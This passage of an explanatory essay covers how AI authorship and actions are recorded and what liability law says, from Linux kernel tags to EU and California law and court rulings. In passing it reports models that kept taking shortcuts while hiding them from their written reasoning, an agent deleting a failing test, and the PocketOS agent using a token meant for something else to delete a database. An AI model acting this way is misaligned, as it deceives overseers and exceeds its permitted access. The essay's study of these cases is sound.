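With so many labels missing, a missing tag is only weak evidence that a commit was made without AI. Suppose AI helped with 40% of all commits and every tag was correct. Out of 100 commits, 10 would have the tag and 30 more would be AI-assisted without it. AI would then have helped with a third of the 90 untagged commits, not much below the 40% for all commits. The labels are probably also biased, because contributors who follow the disclosure rule may be more careful in other ways. If tagged commits turned out to have fewer bugs, the difference might be due more to the contributors than to the models.

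In September, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, joked that AI was an easy thing to blame for an unusually large release candidate. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, notes that the kernel had a tag for AI-assisted commits, which could have shown whether AI was responsible. But few people used the tag, so counting the tags would have shown only the minimum number of AI-assisted commits.

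At a meeting in Prague on October 8, the maintainers decided to drop the tag, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). They still want the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, to explain how a patch came about. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that quotes LWN's report of the meeting, objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI-generated code introduced them. The objection is partly right, because a cover letter doesn't automatically become part of the code's history and an investigator has to find the email. But a tag on a tenth of commits would not have settled many cases either.

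*Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, in the Linux kernel documentation, asks for much more than the tag. Contributors should say which tools they used, give the prompts or a summary of them, identify the parts affected and explain how they tested the result. This information would answer several of the investigator's questions.

Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The document requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The line identifies who is accountable, but it doesn't show where an error began. It is ordinary text, so it doesn't prove who typed it without a separate cryptographic signature.

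Other organisations could copy a rule on the same page, which requires an AI assistant that fixes a bug to state explicitly if it could not build or test the fix. An investigator usually has to infer which checks are missing, because a log records only those that took place, but under this rule the missing check is recorded too. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes how the project now also runs several AI models over each patch as reviewers. This makes the rule more useful, because a person may assume that one of them has tested the patch.

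### Signed steps and signed builds

Users usually run files that a *build* produces from source code, and an attacker or a faulty tool can alter the program at that stage. The open framework in-toto records the steps that software passes through. In its original design, the project's owner first signs a *layout* that lists the required steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a *link* containing hashes of the files that went in and came out. Before release, a program checks that an authorised person or machine signed the link for every step, and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next.

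The layout is closer to a record of duty than anything in PROV or OpenTelemetry, because it exists before the work starts. The law firm could require a signed citation check between formatting and filing. If the associate skipped it, the brief would fail verification, and the firm would find the missed check before the court did. The brief would also fail if the formatting tool ran again after the check, because the hashes would no longer match. The framework can't show whether the associate searched a database or just signed.

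A newer in-toto format, the *attestation*, is a signed statement about a file. Its *subject* identifies the file by its hash, and its *predicate* contains the facts that the signer asserts. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for builds that records what system built the program, with what parameters, and from what source and other components. At SLSA's higher build levels, a hosted service signs the record and keeps the signing key away from the people whose code it builds.

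A SLSA build record can show whether a released program came from the source that somebody reviewed, but not who wrote that source. The tool agentdiff is designed to fill this gap by signing line-by-line records of AI authorship. Newer SLSA levels for source code cover review by two people, but they don't show what the reviewers saw.

Pedigree's *Predicate Specification* (2026) is a draft that extends in-toto to AI authorship. Each attestation ties a commit to a record of who wrote it, which model generated it, which instructions governed the agent and whether a human approved the result. It also classes the work as human, AI-assisted or AI-autonomous, and has a field for the fraction done by humans. That fraction is the least useful part for tracing an error, because even if people wrote 95% of a legal brief, an invented court decision can be in the other 5%.

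Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes an easier method, which copies any "Assisted-by" lines from the commits into a custom field of the build record. When the commits have no such lines, its sample script writes an empty list. A reader could easily take a signed empty list to mean that no AI was involved, though it may only mean that the developers didn't label anything. A third value for "unknown", like the one in Agent Trace, would be more accurate.

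### Images, video and documents

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, does a similar job for media. A camera or editing program attaches a signed *manifest* to a file. The manifest can record which tool made the file, whether generative AI produced it, which edits followed and which earlier files went into it. It includes a hash of the content, so software can detect changes made after signing.

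A C2PA manifest could show a journal that an AI model made a figure in a scientific paper, even if the authors had not mentioned it. It would not show whether the figure was scientifically accurate or which co-author approved it. Taking a screenshot removes the manifest, and many websites discard it when they compress an upload. A missing manifest therefore does not show how an image was made.

### What a hash chain can show

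These records are less useful if somebody can secretly change them after an error is discovered. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable by calculating each entry's fingerprint from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

A toy version of the fingerprint, simple enough to check by hand, adds the number of letters in the entry to three times the previous fingerprint and keeps the last two digits.

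| Entry | Letters | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cites Orrin v. Tasker | 22 | 3 × 0 + 22 = 22 | 22 |
| Associate edits prose | 19 | 3 × 22 + 19 = 85 | 85 |
| Partner approves brief | 20 | 3 × 85 + 20 = 275 | 75 |

After the opposing lawyer complains, someone changes the second entry to "Associate checks citation". That has 23 letters, so its fingerprint becomes 3 × 22 + 23 = 89. The third entry is unchanged, but its fingerprint becomes 87, the last two digits of 3 × 89 + 20 = 287. Anyone who kept the original 75 can see that the log has changed.

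The toy version is easy to cheat, since any replacement with 19 letters would go unnoticed. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which there is no known practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Not every hash function gives this protection. The example in Agent Trace uses murmur3, which is fast and good for recognising code that has moved, but it wasn't designed to resist deliberate forgery. Git's commits form a hash chain, but a git note is outside the hash of the commit it describes, so someone can change the note without changing the commit's identifier.

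A person who controls the whole log can change an entry and then recalculate every fingerprint. The firm should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside its control, such as a timestamping service. The chain then protects everything up to the last fingerprint sent, but later entries are still easy to rewrite.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the associate had typed "Associate checks citation" on the day without checking anything, the final fingerprint would have been 87 from the start and would always match. The chain also can't show that the log was complete. If the associate pasted in a sentence from a second chatbot that wasn't connected to the log, there would be no entry for it, so the chain would have nothing to detect. A second record from an independent source, such as the case-law database's own list of searches,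 would help more with both problems than a stronger hash.

### Whether detectors can replace missing records

If nobody kept records, an investigator may turn to a program that estimates whether an AI wrote the text, but early detectors were poor. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written texts in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it six months later. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reports that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers.

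The best AI-text detectors have improved a great deal. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the strongest commercial product tested made almost no errors on medium and long passages. But a citation is much shorter, and people usually edit a model's text before anyone investigates it.

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) ran AI-written text through a paraphrasing model. One detector, DetectGPT, set to wrongly flag only 1% of human text, caught 70.3% of the AI-written text before paraphrasing and 4.6% after. As a defence, they proposed that the provider keep a record of everything its model generates and search it for similar passages. This search found 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts, also with 1% of human text wrongly flagged.

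Git AI calls detecting AI-written code an "anti-pattern", and agentdiff calls it unreliable, though both projects offer an alternative to detection and so are not neutral. A more basic problem is that even a perfect detector could show only that a model wrote the text. It couldn't show whether the error came from the model's draft, a search result the model copied, or a later edit, or who was supposed to check the work.

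### A model's written reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer or act. An investigator can sometimes learn more about why an error happened from this text than from a list of commands. If the model had written that it had no access to a database and would supply a case that sounded right, that would be strong evidence of how *Orrin v. Tasker* got into the brief.

The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the mentions would have thought the training was working much better than it was. Google gave this as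 an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised a model for writing about cheating on coding tasks, it mostly stopped mentioning the cheating but often continued to cheat. These two cases show that the way a developer trains a model can make its reasoning less informative, but not how often other models leave things out. A customer has no direct way to see whether training has had this effect. Some providers also give customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and the summary may omit the sentence that mattered.

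A log should store a model's reasoning separately from events. A record of the test program running and returning results shows that the tests took place, but the model's statement that it ran them does not. Reasoning is most useful for deciding where to look. If a coding agent mentions a failing test in its reasoning and its next command deletes that test, the reasoning suggests a motive, but the command is the evidence that the test is gone.

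### Storage and privacy

Each time an agent calls a model, it usually sends the whole conversation so far, so saving the full input at every step stores the same text many times. In a run of 156 steps, the average length in LongRCA Bench, suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes of English text. Saving every full input would take about 49 megabytes, while saving only what each step added would take about 0.6 megabytes. The additions are enough to rebuild every input if the software also records whenever it cuts or summarises the conversation. At a thousand runs a day, the full inputs would take up 49 gigabytes daily, which a large company could handle but a small firm might not want to manage.

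Privacy is the harder problem, because a law firm's prompts contain clients' secrets and a coding agent's log may contain passwords. If PocketOS had logged every request in full, the log would have included the token that allowed the agent to delete the database, and anyone who could read the log could have used that token. A log should instead record the token's name and what it permitted. Firms can similarly protect clients by replacing each name with a code. If the same name always gets the same code, an investigator can still trace it from step to step.

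Designers of these standards have mostly dealt with the problem by keeping the content separate from the record. OpenTelemetry's prompt capture is off until a developer turns it on, and Git AI stores only a link to each session in the code's history. That is sensible for a public project, where everyone who downloads the code also gets its history. But an investigator most needs the content, and it can become separated from the record when somebody closes an account or clears out old files. A firm that stores the two separately should check whether the law requires it to keep them for a minimum time, then set one deletion date for both.

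Detailed logs also let managers watch their employees. If a firm uses its log to count the minutes the associate spent on each citation, the associate has a reason to work in programs that the firm doesn't log. Allspaw's argument for blameless postmortems applies here, since people who expect punishment leave out details. The firm could limit who may open the log and for what purpose, for example only to trace an error that someone has already found, and tell its staff about these limits before they start using the log.

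## Laws on liability, logs and disclosure

A complete log doesn't help an investigator who can't get it. For the invented decision *Orrin v. Tasker*, the model's provider may have the prompt, the response and the exact model version, while the law firm has the drafts. The client, who could lose the case because of the error, has none of these.

Those who have the records may also benefit from withholding them. The provider's log could show that its model made up the decision, and the firm's drafts could help the client sue for malpractice. After the PocketOS deletion, Cursor's logs might have shown why its guardrail didn't work, but Cursor had no obvious reason to publish them. Laws can require companies to keep records and hand them over, or put companies without records at a disadvantage.

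### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only for systems it classes as *high-risk*. These include systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires such a system to be able to record events throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. *Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk) requires organisations that use such a system to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

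Neither duty applies yet. The rules were due to cover the listed uses from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to December 2, 2027. For regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Even then, the law firm's drafting model would probably be exempt. The category for justice covers systems used by a judicial authority "or on their behalf", according to the text reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a system that analyses the facts of a case and suggests relevant precedents to a judge. A lawyer could use nearly identical software to write a brief, but none of the examples covers that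 use. One reason for the difference is that a judge's mistake binds people directly, while the other side can challenge a lawyer's. But the exemption would leave firms free to decide whether to keep the records that show where a false citation came from.

The EU AI Act sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short of Article 12 wherever people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. This is a good description of how people miss checks but a less convincing reading of the law, because legislators could have required every log to name the human checker, as they did for biometric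 systems.

The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, to order companies it supervises to keep whatever data it needs to assess compliance. The Office can use the information it collects only to enforce the Act, so an injured person can't count on getting that information from the Office.

### Disclosure and presumptions in EU product liability

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and gives injured people stronger rights. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, one day earlier than the date given before a correction in May. Member states have until December 9 to put it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

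Suppose a hospital's AI clears a brain scan that shows a bleed, and the patient is harmed. A claim against the AI's manufacturer could go like this:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
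3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, causation or both, as long as the patient shows that whatever it presumes is likely. A patient could therefore win without anyone finding out why the AI missed the bleed.

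The third step doesn't cover a company that never logged anything, because a manufacturer has to disclose only evidence it has. But courts must also presume a defect if a product doesn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, and the directive's preamble applies this to products that lack legally required logging. Once the AI Act's logging rules apply, a high-risk system that can't keep logs may therefore be presumed defective.

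The patient has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. But the AI Act lets the hospital delete its logs after six months, unless another law requires it to keep them longer. A patient who learns of the missed bleed after eight months could have a valid claim but no log to support it.

If a radiologist also missed the bleed, the manufacturer would still owe the patient full compensation, though it might recover some of the money from others under national law. This rule is closer to Zimmerman's view of shared responsibility than to Shapley shares. But the patient's own fault can reduce the award.

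The directive also deals with part of Matthias's argument about machines that learn. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software still under the manufacturer's control. It can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

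Most errors in briefs, papers and company software fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. The directive wouldn't cover the cost of PocketOS's deleted database or the value of a client's lost lawsuit. The developer whose personal website lost the contents of 22 tables might have a claim under rules like these, if the site had no professional use. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

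### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. They can still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

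Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay.

If one of PocketOS's customers sued it in California, AB 316 would bar PocketOS from defending itself by saying that the agent had decided to delete the database. PocketOS could still argue that Railway's API should have delayed the deletion, or that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would find and use a token meant for something else. The second argument is close to the barred one, since a lawyer could rephrase "the AI did it by itself" as "we couldn't have predicted what the AI would do". The court would then have to decide what a careful company should have expected, but AB 316 doesn't require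 anyone to keep the records that would help it decide.

The table applies the three laws to cases from earlier in this account, supposing that each happened where and when the law applied.

| Case | AI Act logs | EU product liability | AB 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented decision in a brief | Probably not required | Financial loss not covered | Firm can't blame the AI's autonomy |
| PocketOS deletion | Probably not required | Business data not covered | Neither PocketOS nor Cursor can |
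| AI that misses a brain bleed | Required from August 2028 | Injury covered | Neither hospital nor manufacturer can |

### Whether an opponent can demand the prompts

In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. Two protections limit this. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, and the *work product doctrine* covers material prepared for litigation. In February 2026, two federal judges reached different results on whether these protections cover conversations with a chatbot.

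In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read documents recording a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a former company executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents with a search warrant later seized the documents, about 31 in all.

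Rakoff gave three reasons for denying privilege. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and responses, train on them and disclose them to third parties. Third, Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude. Rakoff considered this a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had meant to discuss the material with them. The documents weren't work product either, because Heppner had written them without his lawyers' direction and they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

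The plaintiff in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment discrimination suit, represented herself and used ChatGPT to help draft her filings. The National Law Review reports that the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI, including prompts, outputs and activity logs. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* quotes her objection that they "cannot discover what I think". Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti agreed with her and treated the material as work product. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes him calling AI programs "tools, not persons". He reasoned that hardly any modern drafting would be protected if uploading information to an AI program removed the protection.

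The facts explain part of the difference. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers but worked without their direction. Sharing a document with almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, but work product usually loses its protection only if an opponent sees it or is likely to. The judges also seem to disagree about the law. Rakoff rejected an earlier decision that had protected material a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction. His approach could give a client with a lawyer less protection than someone who can't afford one.

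Commentators disagree about whether using a chatbot is more like talking to someone or more like using a word processor. Bridget McCormack and Shlomo Klapper's "The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor" criticises *Heppner*, while the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's "Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor" defends it. Rakoff had responded to the comparison with ordinary software by saying that using a cloud-based word processor isn't automatically privileged either.

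Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable* counts at least eight opinions on AI material within about four months of *Heppner*, and calls *Heppner* the outlier. All came from trial-level judges, so none binds other courts. Gil (2026) reports in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that a Texas court also protected a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute.

Expert witnesses are less able to keep their prompts private. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling about an expert whose team used AI prompts to select the documents she reviewed. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, which the federal rules require experts to disclose. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. If they had filtered out a document that contradicted her, a reader of her report could not have known.

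The firm would have a stronger argument than Heppner for withholding the prompt behind the brief, because the associate is a lawyer who was preparing for litigation. The opposing side might therefore never see the prompt that produced *Orrin v. Tasker*. But work product protection covers documents, not the facts in them, so the firm could still have to reveal which tool wrote the paragraph and whether anyone looked up the decision. The client has a better chance of seeing the prompt than the opponent does, because the privilege belongs to the client, who can usually ask for the firm's file.

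### What tool makers answer for

The makers of AI tools use their contracts to make users responsible for checking the output. Under OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, users should not rely on its output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. The terms also limit the company's liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. If that clause held up, a firm that paid $240 for a year's subscription and lost a $200,000 client could recover about 0.1% of its loss. Under the EU directive, such a clause would have no effect against an injured person, but the directive doesn't cover the firm's loss.

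*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how hard it can be to win a lawsuit over false AI output. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked, found the claim was false and didn't publish it. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She noted that OpenAI warned users about errors and that the journalist hadn't believed the output. She also found that OpenAI hadn't been negligent and that Walters couldn't recover damages.

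A maker that warns its users about errors can defend itself whether or not they check its output. The journalist's check prevented most of the harm, which left little basis for a claim against OpenAI. If he had published the accusation without checking it, OpenAI could have argued that he had ignored its warnings.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) states that courts have no settled product liability doctrine for failures in AI legal research. The researchers think one could develop, because a New York court let claims about the design of social media algorithms proceed in *Nazario v. ByteDance*. A lawyer could argue that a research tool is defective if it displays citations without looking them up, or that its warnings are inadequate. Another obstacle is that American courts often leave purely financial losses to contract law, in which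 case the $100 limit applies.

Restrepo and colleagues also argue that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk, which matters because AB 316 still allows defendants to argue that a harm was unforeseeable. Their evidence is a deliberately simple model that represents each kind of text as a vector. At each step, the model picks the kind whose vector has the largest dot product with a weighted average of the vectors for the text so far. It produces six correct passages and then switches to a fabricated one.

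By the researchers' own numbers, the difficult legal question in the prompt pushes the program away from fabrication, although they blame it for the switch. The vector for correct law is (0.8, 0, 0) and the one for fabrication is (0.9, 0.5, 0). The difference, (0.1, 0.5, 0), has a dot product of −0.12 with the vector for the difficult question, (−0.2, −0.2, 0). Correct passages push the program towards fabrication, at +0.08 each before weighting. The researchers chose these vectors themselves, so the result is weak evidence about real products. Better evidence that makers could foresee invented citations includes the more than 2,300 decisions in Charlotin's database and the mathematical argument by Kalai and colleagues.

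### Why people might avoid keeping records

A lawyer advising the firm might tell it to log as little as possible. A detailed log helps the firm when its staff did their work and hurts it when they didn't, and the firm can't know in advance which it will be. The log would also contain clients' secrets, and in some courts an opponent might get to read it.

Courts can demand very large numbers of records. McGrath North (2026) describes a ruling that required OpenAI to give 20 million chat logs to plaintiffs in a copyright suit. In 2025 a judge in the same litigation had ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The *Washington Post*, quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), calls chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data". Most of the people in the OpenAI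 logs had no part in the dispute, and a rule requiring providers to keep every prompt for years would expose the chats of many more people like them.

Some courts now favour deleting data given to AI tools. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a court barred the parties from putting confidential material into AI tools unless the provider's contract forbids training on it. *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* (Smith, 2026) adds that the contract must also give a right to have the data deleted. This right protects the other side's secrets, but using it too early could destroy the only record of what the model received. If the court allows it, the firm could keep its own encrypted copy until the case ends.

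American law punishes people more for destroying records than for never making them. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information. If it loses irreplaceable information, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information before telling a jury to presume it was unfavourable.

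If the firm routinely deletes its chats after 30 days and the opposing lawyer complains on day 40, the firm has probably done nothing wrong. If the complaint comes on day 20 and the associate deletes the chat that evening, a judge could well infer that the chat was damaging. A firm that never logged anything doesn't face this risk. Even when a court draws the inference, it decides who loses the argument without recovering the missing evidence, so nobody learns whether the model or the formatting tool made the mistake.

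American aviation encourages people to report safety problems by limiting their risk of punishment. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which punishes violations, and removes names before sharing reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if they have had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't extend to crimes or accidents, and it covers only the report, so the FAA can still act on information from other sources.

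Bar associations could set up a similar reporting system for false citations that lawyers catch before filing. Charlotin's database leaves these errors out, and reports of them could show which tools alter citations and at which step. A lawyer who had already misled a judge would get no protection, and a client harmed by an error could still sue using the firm's files.

Protected reports wouldn't replace logs, though. The law also requires airliners to carry flight recorders. American law restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings in lawsuits, and a judge can normally order one disclosed only after finding that a party needs it for a fair trial. The law could require firms to keep AI logs on similar terms, sealed unless someone finds an error and a judge decides that the logs are needed to explain it. This would answer much of the objection about surveillance but less of the one about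 liability, because a log that explains an error will sometimes show that the firm was at fault.
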